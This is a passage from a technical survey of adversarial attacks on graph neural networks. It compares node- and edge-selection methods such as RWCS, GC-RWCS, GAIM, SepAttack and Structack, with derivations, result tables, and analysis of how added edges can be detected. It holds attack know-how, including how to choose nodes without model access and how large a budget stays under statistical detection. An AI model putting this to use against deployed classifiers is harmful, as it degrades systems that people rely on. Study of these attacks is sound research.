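where $H_{jk}$ is the model's score for node $j$ and class $k$ before softmax, and $y_j$ is the true class. If the attacker adds a small $\epsilon$ to the features of node $i$, the loss changes by approximately

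$$\Delta_i \approx \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial H_j}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\,\epsilon$$

The first factor is how node $j$'s loss changes with its class scores, and the second is how those scores change with node $i$'s features. An attacker without access to the model cannot compute either factor, but two assumptions remove the unknown quantities.

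The second factor depends on the graph and the learned weights. If each layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, the averaging weights are $M_{ji} = 1/(d_j+1)$ when $i$ is $j$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. These are also the transition probabilities of a random walk that at each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours. After $L$ layers, node $i$'s features reach node $j$ with weight $[M^L]_{ji}$, the probability that an $L$-step walk from $j$ ends at $i$. ReLU, however, blocks some of the routes through the network. Ma and colleagues assume that every route is open with the same probability $\rho$, so the expected response is $\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}$ times the product of the weight matrices.

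The first factor depends on the node's true label and on the prediction. Here they assume that every node's label comes from the same distribution and that the model's chance of confusing one class with another is the same everywhere. The expected first factor is then the same for every node. Everything except the walk probabilities collapses into a constant $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] \approx C \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}, \qquad I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} [M^L]_{ji}$$

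As long as $\epsilon$ points in a harmful direction, $C$ is positive and does not affect the ranking. The score $I_i$ is the random-walk column sum (RWCS). If one walker starts at each node and takes $L$ steps, $I_i$ is the expected number of walkers that finish at node $i$.

For $L=2$, we compute the scores on the eight-node graph in two rounds. Every node starts with a score of 1 and divides it equally among itself and its neighbours. Node 1 then gets 1/5 from itself, 1/5 from node 5, 1/3 each from nodes 2 and 3, and 1/2 from node 4, a total of 1.567. Nodes 2, 3, 6 and 7 have 0.867, and nodes 4 and 8 have 0.7. Dividing these scores in the same way gives 1.554 for nodes 1 and 5, 0.891 for nodes 2, 3, 6 and 7, and 0.663 for nodes 4 and 8.

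Unlike PageRank, RWCS uses a walk with a fixed length and no random jumps. This difference matters less than the length of the walk. On a connected undirected graph with $E$ edges, the starting point of a long walk without jumps stops affecting where it ends, and $I_i$ approaches $N(d_i+1)/(2E+N)$. In the example, this limit is 1.538, 0.923 and 0.615 for the three groups. RWCS therefore ranks nodes by degree when $L$ is large. When $L$ is small, a node's score also depends on its neighbours' degrees. In one step, a neighbour with no other edges adds 1/2 to the score, while a neighbour with nine edges adds 1/10.

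The assumptions are strong. The standard GCN scales each neighbour's contribution by both nodes' degrees instead of taking a plain average. Errors also cluster in real graphs, since a node is more likely to be misclassified when most of its neighbours belong to another class. The loss is also a problem. When node $j$ is correctly classified, its true class has the highest score, so $\mathcal{L}_j$ is zero and a small enough change leaves it at zero. To first order, the whole increase in loss therefore comes from nodes that the model already misclassifies.

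### Diminishing returns and the greedy correction

Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with increasingly large feature changes. When they chose nodes by RWCS, cross-entropy loss rose almost linearly, and much faster than when they chose nodes by degree or betweenness, but the drop in accuracy soon levelled off. Choosing nodes by PageRank gave almost the same results as RWCS.

The loss can keep growing at nodes whose predictions have already flipped, as in the edge attacks that Geisler and colleagues studied. Choosing several nodes wastes more of the attack's effort, because high-scoring nodes often lie close together and affect the same neighbours. If attacking one node is enough to flip a neighbour's prediction, attacking a second node nearby has no further benefit at that neighbour.

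Ma and colleagues formalise this with the misclassification rate $h(S)$ after an attack on the set $S$. If attacking more nodes never repairs a prediction, and every prediction that can be flipped can be flipped through a single attacked node, then each attacked node "covers" a fixed group of victims, and $h(S)$ counts the nodes that at least one member of $S$ covers. This makes $h$ submodular, which means that adding a node to a set increases $h$ by no more than adding it to a smaller part of that set would. Picking the best remaining candidate one at a time is then guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

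Their theorem relaxes the single-node condition only slightly. Of the nodes that a group of attacked nodes can flip, more than $r/(r+1)$ must be vulnerable to one member alone. With 27 attacked nodes, about 1% of Cora, that is over 96%. The guarantee also applies to greedy selection by $h$ itself, which an attacker without the model cannot compute. The theorem is best read as a reason to spread the chosen nodes out, and their greedily corrected method, GC-RWCS, does this with a rough substitute for $h$:

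1. In each row of $M^L$, replace the $l$ largest non-zero entries with 1 and the rest with 0. Row $j$ now marks the nodes with the most influence on node $j$.
2. Choose the eligible node with the most 1s in its column.
3. Set every row that has a 1 in that column to zero, on the assumption that those nodes are now misclassified.
4. Remove the chosen node and all nodes within $k$ steps of it from the candidates, and repeat.

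In the example, a cap of $m=3$ stops the attacker from choosing nodes 1 and 5, and RWCS gives nodes 2, 3, 6 and 7 the same score of 0.891. An attacker choosing two nodes might pick 2 and 3, which influence exactly the same nodes. In GC-RWCS with $L=2$, $l=5$ and $k=1$, the rows of nodes 1 to 4 mark nodes 1 to 5, and the rows of nodes 5 to 8 mark node 1 and nodes 5 to 8. All six eligible nodes therefore start with a score of 4. If the attacker picks node 2, the first four rows become zero, node 4's score drops to zero, and node 3 is removed from the list because it is a neighbour of node 2. The attacker must then choose the second node from 6, 7 and 8, in the other half of the graph. The drawback of replacing probabilities with ones and zeros is that node 4 starts with the same score as node 2, although it has less influence.

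### Results with a cap on degree

Ma and colleagues tested these rankings on three citation graphs, averaging over 40 random splits of the data. The attacker could change 1% of the nodes, and $m$ was the lowest degree among the 10% of nodes with the most neighbours. They used $L=4$, $l=30$ and $k=1$ throughout. The table gives accuracy (%) after the attack for a two-layer GCN and for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

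| | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PubMed | GAT, Cora | GAT, Citeseer | GAT, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 73.9 |
| Degree | 78.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 68.9 | 78.5 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 63.4 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
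| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 |

Degree beat both PageRank and RWCS in every column, despite the derivation behind RWCS. On the GAT for Cora, PageRank did less damage than random choice. GC-RWCS was the strongest in five of the six columns and matched degree within the margin of error in the sixth. Its advantage over degree was only a point or two on the GCN for PubMed but five to eight points on the GAT. It was also large on a seven-layer jumping knowledge network (JK-Net), a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers. On Cora, degree reduced the JK-Net's accuracy from 86.2% to 60.7%, and GC-RWCS reduced it to 52.7%.

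Lowering the cap hurts some rankings much more than others. These are the results for the GAT on Cora when $m$ is the lowest degree among the top 10%, 20% or 30% of nodes:

| | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| Degree | 66.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Betweenness | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| PageRank | 74.3 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| RWCS | 71.1 | 74.6 | 82.5 |
| GC-RWCS | 58.1 | 57.9 | 63.0 |

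With the tightest cap, PageRank and RWCS left the model's accuracy above 82%, far higher than choosing random nodes did, probably because they give extra weight to neighbours with few edges. Once the cap excludes the hubs, the highest-scoring eligible nodes are those at the centre of small clusters whose members have hardly any other connections. Changing such a node has a strong effect on a few others and almost none on the rest of the graph. Ranking by degree avoids this because it counts all neighbours equally, and GC-RWCS avoids it by counting affected nodes instead of adding up the strength of the effects.

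An attacker doesn't need to know how many layers the model has, because changing $L$ from 3 to 7 typically moved the accuracy after GC-RWCS by less than two points. The attacker must still know which features to change. In these experiments, $\epsilon$ changed the 2% of features with the largest average gradients in the victim model, each in the harmful direction. Ma and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for domain knowledge, such as knowing that age matters for predicting income.

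They also ran a stricter test on two synthetic graphs, where the attacker knew a couple of important features but had no information from the trained model. With the loosest cap, GC-RWCS lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0% on one graph, while ranking by degree lowered it to 77.9%. On the other graph the two methods were level. The structural ranking therefore works without access to the model, though its advantage over degree is less certain in this setting.

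### Influence maximisation

GC-RWCS makes an all-or-nothing guess about which nodes an attack has already flipped. Two later methods, InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm, use a gradual version of this guess. According to *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), both treat the attack as influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a few people to start a trend so that it reaches as many others as possible. In the usual threshold model, a person joins the trend once the combined influence of those who have already joined passes that person's threshold.

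The same linear approximation that gave RWCS leads to this model. Attacking the set $S$ shifts node $j$'s class scores in proportion to $\sum_{i \in S}[M^L]_{ji}$, and the prediction flips when this sum exceeds a threshold $\theta_j$. The threshold depends on the node's margin and on the model's weights, which the attacker cannot see, so the attacker treats it as random. If it is uniformly distributed up to a limit $a$, the expected number of errors rises with

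$$\sum_j \min\left(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\; a\right)$$

InfMax-Unif increases this quantity greedily, one node at a time. Influence on node $j$ counts only until it reaches $a$. If $a$ is very large, the limit never applies, and the formula gives the same ranking as RWCS. InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution instead, which makes the returns diminish smoothly.

In the example, RWCS gives nodes 3 and 6 identical scores. But if $a = 0.1$ and the attacker has already chosen node 2, node 6 would add 0.36 and node 3 only 0.04, because nodes 1 to 4 have reached the limit.

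Yang and colleagues reran all these methods on two-layer models, again changing 1% of the nodes and excluding the top 10% by degree. The table shows accuracy (%) after the attack, with their own method, GAIM, in the last row.

| | GCN, Cora | GAT, Cora | GCN, PubMed | GAT, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Random | 82.6 | 71.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| Degree | 80.0 | 64.1 | 74.3 | 53.7 |
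| PageRank | 81.9 | 70.9 | 76.6 | 58.7 |
| RWCS | 80.7 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| GC-RWCS | 83.1 | 54.4 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| InfMax-Unif | 83.5 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| GAIM | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 47.8 |

InfMax-Unif was the best method against the GAT on Cora. On PubMed, though, GC-RWCS and InfMax-Unif did much less damage than degree, and less than even random choice. This contradicts the results of Ma and colleagues, where GC-RWCS beat degree on PubMed with both models. RWCS and PageRank were also almost interchangeable in the earlier experiments, but here they are 20 points apart on the GAT for PubMed. A gap this large suggests a difference in implementation or settings, but the difference can't be identified from the results. Degree is the safer baseline for now, since it beat random choice on all three citation graphs in both sets of experiments.

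Yang and colleagues left the random-walk methods out of their tests on the larger graphs Flickr and Reddit because $M^L$ takes too much computation. An attacker can compute RWCS without forming this matrix by passing scores along the edges $L$ times, as in the worked example. For Reddit, which has 11.6 million edges, this takes about 94 million steps when $L=4$. GC-RWCS and InfMax are harder to scale because they need individual entries of $M^L$.

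GAIM chooses the nodes and the feature changes together. It trains a linear surrogate model, in which the effect of node $i$'s features on node $j$ is a fixed weight times a sum over features. To find the most harmful change, the attacker therefore only has to set each feature to its upper or lower limit and keep the few changes that contribute most. GAIM repeats this for every node within reach of $i$, and scores $i$ by how many of their predictions it could flip to the same class. It counts each victim towards only one chosen node, which spreads out the choices much as GC-RWCS does.

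GAIM's large advantage comes mainly from fitting the feature change to each node. When Yang and colleagues made it apply one common change to all the chosen nodes, as the other methods do, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7%, compared with 67.4% for the full method and 80.0% when nodes were chosen by degree. Choosing better nodes therefore lowers accuracy by about two points, and fitting the change to each node lowers it by about another ten. The comparison with structural rankings is also uneven because GAIM's attacker knows more. Yang and colleagues call the attack black-box because it never accesses the victim model, but it is grey-box in the terms used here because the attacker needs labels to train a surrogate.

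### The separation principle

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, ask how an attacker who can alter every node should divide a fixed amount of change among them. In the linear form of a GCN, adding $\Delta X$ to the features changes the output by $\hat{A}^L \Delta X\, W$. They look for the $\Delta X$ that makes this change as large as possible when the squares of its entries may add up to at most $\gamma$. Their theorem gives the answer directly:

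$$\Delta X^{*} = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}\;w_1^{\top}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{d_i+1}$$

Every node gets the same pattern of feature changes, $w_1$, which depends only on the model and is the combination of features that the weights $W$ amplify most. The vector $s$ depends only on the graph and scales the change at each node by $\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the node's degree.

The square root comes from the GCN's scaling. Averaging with $\hat{A}$ normally shrinks a signal, because differences between neighbours cancel, and it can never make one larger. The vector $s$ is the one pattern that passes through a connected graph unchanged:

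$$\sum_j \hat{A}_{ij}\, s_j = \sum_j \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\sqrt{d_j+1} = \frac{d_i+1}{\sqrt{d_i+1}} = s_i$$

Because this holds for each round of averaging, the best way to divide the budget is the same for any number of layers. In the example, the changes at nodes of degree 4, 2 and 1 are in the ratio 2.24 to 1.73 to 1.41. The budget is measured in squared changes, so nodes 1 and 5 each get 19% of it and nodes 4 and 8 each get 8%. These shares equal the long-walk limit of RWCS divided by the number of nodes, so the two derivations give the same dependence on degree even though they start from different losses. High-degree nodes are the better targets only for feature changes, and attackers who add edges usually do better with low-degree endpoints.

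The theorem applies to an easier problem than a real attacker faces, with no ReLU and with features that can take any value, whereas the words in Cora and Citeseer are either present or absent. The easier problem's optimum can be smaller than the original's, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is at least as large. ReLU can switch off a hidden unit that would have cancelled another, and the output then changes more than in the linear model. The theorem's solution also maximises the size of the change in the output rather than the number of errors, so it has the same weakness as RWCS. For an attacker limited to certain nodes, Mafi and colleagues keep the square-root rule on those nodes and set the rest to zero, but they present this as a heuristic with no guarantee, and the rule doesn't specify which nodes to acquire.

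Their attack, SepAttack, applies the formula to an ordinary GCN with ReLU. An ablation replaces each of the formula's two parts in turn with a random vector of the same length. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at the largest budget.

| | Features | Random features, degree rule | Random division, best features | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | binary | 0.0 | 1.5 | 17.2 |
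| Citeseer | binary | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 0.1 | 11.2 | 57.4 |
| PubMed | continuous | 0.1 | 11.1 | 43.7 |

Choosing nodes by degree does no damage unless the attacker also changes their features in a harmful direction. An attacker who sees only the edges can therefore find good nodes to attack, but needs some knowledge of the features to do damage.

The table also overstates the importance of the degree rule. The random division contains both positive and negative numbers, so changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancel. A better comparison is an equal division, which uses the best features and changes every node by the same amount. SepAttack beat it by only 3 to 10 points at the same budget, so most of the benefit of the graph part comes from pushing all nodes in the same direction.

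For a single target $t$, the target's column of $\hat{A}^L$ replaces $s$ in the formula, so the attacker should favour the nodes with the most influence on that target. For node 4 in the example, the best choice after the target itself is node 1. With five feature changes made directly at the target, SepAttack flipped 23.0% of targets on Cora, compared with 19.5% for Nettack when both could change only features. SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target, and Nettack took about 350. The degree rule cannot explain the higher success rate, because a direct attack makes all its changes at one node. SepAttack probably did better because it uses the victim's own weights, while Nettack relies on a surrogate.

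Mafi and colleagues also built the changes on a GCN and applied them to four other kinds of GNN, including GAT and JK-Net. On the two graphs with continuous features, accuracy fell by 97% to 104% as much as it did on the GCN. On the graphs with binary features, it fell by only 27% to 73% as much on Cora and 20% to 43% as much on Citeseer. The degree part of the attack is identical for every model trained on a graph, so the weaker effect must come from the feature direction, which differs between models when features are binary. PGD, an attack that follows the gradient for 40 steps, kept 75% to 92% of its effect on Cora and 64% to 88% on Citeseer when transferred.

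PGD also did more damage than SepAttack to the original GCN on all four citation graphs. It lowered accuracy by 76 points on Cora-ML, compared with 57 for SepAttack, and by 24 points on Citeseer, compared with 12.5. SepAttack did better on three small heterophilous graphs, where its average misclassification rate was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than that of the best gradient attack. Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix for those graphs is 2.2 to 2.3. It would be exactly 1 with the undirected scaling used in the theorem, so the proof doesn't cover these results.

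## Choosing edges to add from graph structure alone

Hubs suit feature changes but are usually poor endpoints for added edges. Structack, a structure-only attack by Hussain and colleagues, connects nodes that have few edges and lie far apart. It is a global poisoning attack, and the attacker needs only a copy of the graph and the ability to connect any two nodes.

### How degree limits a neighbour's influence

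The preference for low-degree nodes comes from the GCN's scaling. In the linear form of the model with $K$ rounds of averaging, the weight of node $w$'s features in node $u$'s final vector is the entry of $\hat{A}^K$ for $u$ and $w$. Each step along a route from $i$ to $j$ multiplies the weight by $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$. A node in the middle of the route belongs to two steps and so contributes a factor of $1/(d+1)$. The nodes at the two ends belong to one step each and contribute only the square root of that. Adding up all routes gives

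$$[\hat{A}^K]_{uw} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_w+1)}} \sum_{\text{routes}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{d_{v_i}+1}$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_{K-1}$ are the nodes in the middle of a route. Other things being equal, a neighbour's influence falls as one over the square root of the product of the two degrees. In the eight-node example, a new edge from node 4 would bring in 0.33 of node 8's vector in one round or 0.29 of node 6's, compared with the 0.24 already calculated for node 5.

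The formula counts only the features of $w$, but in the second round $w$ also passes on what it received from its own neighbours. A hub gives each neighbour a small weight but has many neighbours, so as the degree of $w$ grows, the total weight that arrives through $w$ falls much more slowly than the weight on $w$'s own features. A hub surrounded by nodes of the wrong class can therefore still do harm, and the formula overstates the advantage of low-degree neighbours.

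### Distance as a substitute for class

An attacker without labels or features cannot tell which pairs of nodes belong to different classes, so Hussain and colleagues use distance in the graph as a substitute. They reason that nodes in the same community, a group with many edges inside it and few to the outside, tend to share a class and have short paths between them. An edge added between distant nodes is therefore likely to connect different communities, and probably different classes.

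Each step in this argument tends to hold but can fail. In a heterophilous graph, communities might not correspond to classes at all, and Hussain and colleagues did not test Structack on such a graph.

They tried three measures of similarity:

- **Distance** is the length of the shortest path, with longer paths counting as lower similarity.
- **Community similarity** first divides the graph into communities with the Louvain method, a fast standard algorithm. The similarity of two nodes is then the density of edges between their communities, meaning the share of possible edges that exist.
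- **Katz similarity** counts routes of every length between two nodes but gives longer routes less weight. In matrix form it is $\sum_i (\alpha A)^i$, with $\alpha$ small enough for the sum to converge.

The eight-node graph divides into two communities, nodes 1 to 4 and nodes 5 to 8. The edge density is 4/6 (0.67) within each community and 1/16 (0.06) between them. Community similarity therefore gives node 4 the same score with each of nodes 5, 6, 7 and 8. Distance is a slightly finer measure, since node 5 is two steps from node 4 and the other three are three steps away.

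### The procedure

With a budget of $k$ edges, Structack works as follows:

1. Rank all nodes by a centrality measure and keep the $2k$ lowest.
2. Put the $k$ lowest of these in one group and the other $k$ in a second group.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair with one node from each group.
4. Match each node in the first group with one in the second so that the total similarity is as small as possible.
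5. Add an edge between the nodes in each matched pair.

The fourth step uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best matching exactly in time proportional to $k^3$. Structack chooses all its edges at once, so unlike a greedy attack, it doesn't have to recompute scores on an altered graph.

In the example, with a budget of one, Structack connects nodes 4 and 8, the only nodes with degree 1. With a budget of two, nodes 4 and 8 form the first group, and two of the four nodes with degree 2 form the second. Suppose these are nodes 2 and 6. Connecting 4 to 2 and 8 to 6 would give a total distance of 4, while connecting 4 to 6 and 8 to 2 would give 6. Structack chooses the second matching, so both new edges run between the two halves of the graph.

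The edge 4-8 also shows how an attack is weaker when the attacker can't see features. Node 8 has one word from each class, so its own features barely move node 4 toward either class. Over two rounds of averaging, this edge raises the weight of the second-class nodes 5, 6 and 7 in node 4's average from 0.06 to 0.14. An edge to node 6 would have raised it to 0.37.

The scores differ greatly in how much computation they require. In the table, $N$ is the number of nodes, $E$ the number of edges and $t$ the number of iterations, typically about 100. The last two columns give Hussain and colleagues' measurements on PubMed with a budget of 5% of the edges.

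| Score | Time grows with | Time on PubMed | Memory on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | $E$ | 3 seconds | 0.4 GB |
| PageRank | $tE$ | 21 seconds | 0.5 GB |
| Eigenvector centrality | $E$ | 22 seconds | 0.4 GB |
| Closeness | $NE$ | 66 minutes | 0.4 GB |
| Betweenness | $NE$ | 5.4 hours | 0.4 GB |
| Community similarity | $E$ | 2 minutes | 1.1 GB |
| Distance | $kE$ | 8 minutes | 2.2 GB |
| Katz similarity | $tE$ | 100 minutes | 13.9 GB |

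Katz similarity needs a lot of memory because it stores a value for every pair of nodes. Closeness and betweenness are slow to compute because they require shortest paths from every node in the graph.

### Tests of the two rules

Hussain and colleagues first tested degree and distance separately on the Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML, Polblogs and PubMed graphs. In each trial they added 5% more edges and trained a GCN on the altered graph.

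To test the effect of degree, they sorted the nodes by degree into ten equal groups. For each pair of groups, they connected random nodes from one to random nodes from the other. Edges between low-degree nodes did the most damage, and edges between high-degree nodes did the least. To test distance, they picked a random node for each new edge, sorted all nodes into ten groups by their distance from it, and connected it to a random node in one group. Accuracy fell further when they used more distant groups.

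These tests are controlled because the endpoints were random apart from the property that varied. They do not show which endpoint of an edge matters more, because in a global attack each endpoint is both a possible victim and a new neighbour of the other.

Hussain and colleagues also ran Structack with each rule replaced by random choice. The table gives the GCN's accuracy (%) with degree as the centrality measure and community similarity for the matching.

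| | Random edges | Low degree only | Community only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.6 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| Cora | 80.6 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| Cora-ML | 82.2 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| Polblogs | 83.6 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| PubMed | 85.9 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 84.8 |

On Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed, the low-degree rule accounts for most of the advantage over random edges. On Cora it accounts for slightly less than half, and the rest appears only when both rules are combined. The community rule alone has almost no effect on any of these four citation graphs. It matters more on Polblogs, and one likely reason is that Polblogs has only two classes, while Cora has seven. If the classes in each graph were equally large, 86% of random node pairs in Cora would already connect different classes, compared with half in Polblogs, so a rule for finding such pairs could add little on Cora.

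An attack on Polblogs also has little scope to choose nodes by degree. A 5% budget is 835 edges, which have 1,670 endpoints, but the graph has only 1,222 nodes. Some nodes must therefore have received more than one edge, and the attack could not have used only low-degree nodes.

The choice of centrality measure also matters. On Cora with community matching, degree, PageRank and betweenness reduced accuracy to about 79%, while closeness and eigenvector centrality left it at about 80%, hardly better than choosing nodes at random. A node can be far from the centre of a graph and still have several edges, so these two measures probably select fewer nodes of very low degree. Across all five graphs, the seven best combinations all used degree, PageRank or betweenness, and did not differ significantly from one another.

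### Comparison with better-informed attacks

The next table compares two versions of Structack with attacks that use more information. Metattack is grey-box, and DICE uses every node's class. PGD and MinMax are white-box attacks that follow the victim's gradients, and MinMax also accounts for the victim being retrained. Each attack could change 5% of the edges. The figures are the GCN's accuracy (%), averaged over five splits of the data.

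| | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random edges | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Structack, degree and community | 71.9 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| Structack, PageRank and Katz | 71.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | did not finish |
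| MinMax | 69.0 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

Hussain and colleagues describe Structack as comparable to the informed attacks. That is accurate for Cora-ML, where it equals Metattack and PGD, but it understates Structack's effect on Polblogs, where it does the most damage. Polblogs has no node features, so the informed attackers have less of an advantage there. On Citeseer, Structack has almost no effect, while PGD lowers accuracy by eight points. Much of Structack's effect on the other datasets comes from adding edges of any kind. On Cora, adding random edges lowers the GCN's accuracy by 2.9 points, and Structack's choice of endpoints lowers it by only about two more.

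Speed is a clearer advantage. The version with degree and community similarity took three seconds on Cora, compared with nearly eight minutes for Metattack and twelve for PGD. On PubMed, it took under two minutes and used 0.9 GB of memory, while PGD needed 26 hours and about 20 GB, and Metattack was still running after three weeks. The PubMed times exaggerate the gap because the three informed attacks (Metattack, PGD and MinMax) did not fit into the 16 GB of GPU memory and had to run on CPUs.

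### Detecting the added edges

Structack's edges are easy to detect because they change the lower end of the degree distribution. Hussain and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the nodes' degrees and clustering coefficients before and after each attack. They called an attack unnoticeable if neither distribution differed significantly at the 5% level. The table shows the largest unnoticeable budget they found, as a percentage of the edges.

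| | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structack with degree | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random edges | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DICE | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Metattack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | did not finish |
| PGD | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

The accuracy figures above come from a 5% budget, which is 5 to 25 times Structack's limit. The choice of similarity measure did not affect that limit.

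A short calculation explains Structack's row. The attack gives one extra edge to each of $2k$ low-degree nodes. If these nodes all start with the same degree, this creates a gap of $2k/N$ between the two degree distributions. The test detects a gap larger than about $1.36\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 3.9% on Cora. A budget of 0.75% passes there because it changes 76 nodes, or 3.1%, while a budget of 1% changes 100 nodes, or 4.0%, and fails. The same calculation gives the right limit for the other four graphs. The attacker can add roughly $\sqrt{N}$ edges without failing the test, which is about 48 on Cora and 135 on PubMed. As a share of all edges, the safe budget therefore shrinks as the graph grows.

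A drop in a node's clustering coefficient is a second warning sign, because new edges between distant nodes rarely complete a triangle. In the example, node 2's two neighbours are connected to each other, so its coefficient is 1. Adding the edge 2-8 lowers it to 1/3. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with its own experiments, also found that clustering coefficients fall as the share of changed edges rises. This test doesn't work for nodes with a single edge, because they have no pair of neighbours before the attack.

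Both tests need a copy of the original graph, and a real network's distributions also change as it grows. A defender can examine individual nodes instead. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise attacked nodes from 17 structural properties, such as degree, betweenness and clustering. Using only the four most informative properties, the classifier was right 82% of the time for Nettack on Cora and 97% for Metattack. These figures cover only attacks that changed a prediction.

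### Why studies disagree about degree

Structack's results suggest that attackers should prefer nodes with few edges, and some studies of other attacks agree. Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges that Metattack added to Cora-ML with those already there. They found a slight tendency towards low-degree nodes and long paths, but no clear distinction. The 2024 analysis in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* points the other way. Its first version compared the nodes and edges that attacks had changed with the rest of the graph, and the changed ones scored higher on nearly every measure of centrality. These are its average degrees:

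| Attack | Untouched nodes | Touched nodes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% of edges | 3.35 | 4.41 | 1.06 |
| Random, 10% of edges | 3.35 | 4.51 | 1.16 |
| Nettack, 2 changes per target | 3.69 | 4.36 | 0.68 |
| Nettack, 4 changes per target | 3.40 | 4.90 | 1.51 |
| Metattack, 5% of edges | 3.35 | 5.13 | 1.78 |
| Metattack, 10% of edges | 3.36 | 5.51 | 2.15 |

The nodes that the random attack touched have about one more edge than the others, even though the attack should select nodes regardless of their degree. This is probably because the degrees include the edges that the attack added. An average node that gained one edge, or occasionally two, would show this gap.

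The same effect could account for Nettack's figures. If Nettack connects a target to two new neighbours, the target gains two edges and each neighbour gains one, an average gain of 1.33 edges across the three nodes. The reported gap is 0.68, so these nodes may have had fewer edges than average before the attack. This is a rough estimate, because Nettack also deleted some edges.

Metattack's gap is larger than the random attack's, and its cause is less certain. Metattack may tend to choose nodes that are already somewhat better connected, or it may add several edges to the same few nodes and so turn them into hubs. Comparing the nodes' degrees before the attack would show which explanation is right.

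Other centrality measures rise for the same reason. Adding the edge 4-8 to the example doubles node 4's degree and raises its betweenness from 0 to 1.5, because some shortest paths to node 8 now run through it. Measuring node 4 after the attack therefore overstates how central it was when the attacker chose it. New edges between distant nodes also tend to carry many shortest paths. In the 2024 analysis, the edges that Metattack added had about three times the betweenness of existing edges, and randomly added edges had nearly twice as much as existing edges.

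Averaging over all touched nodes also mixes targets with their new neighbours, which change in different ways. Zhu, Shan and colleagues measured the two separately. Under Nettack, the target's degree and betweenness rose, while the average degree of its neighbours fell. The target looks more central because it has gained edges, and its neighbours' average degree falls because those edges connect it to nodes with few edges.

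Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GUARD*, ran three gradient-based attacks on Cora and PubMed and found that most of the new neighbours the attacks chose had a degree of 2 or less. The attacks often chose the same nodes, with the 50 most popular accounting for nearly 90% of the choices on Cora and 80% on PubMed. For a one-layer GCN, Li and colleagues show that the gradient for a new edge contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d_v}$, which is larger when the new neighbour's degree, $d_v$, is lower.

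Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, report the average degree of the neighbours that their attack chose:

| | Chosen neighbours | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.66 | 4.08 |
| Citeseer | 1.60 | 3.48 |
| PubMed | 1.15 | 4.50 |

These figures partly reflect the method, because the attack shortlists candidates using a score that already divides by the square root of the neighbour's degree. The evidence from GUARD is more independent, since its three attacks have no explicit preference for low degree. But they compute their gradients on a GCN or its linear form, so the model's scaling still influences their choices. Hussain and colleagues' experiment with ten degree groups is the strongest evidence that low-degree endpoints cause more damage, because they chose the nodes within each group at random.

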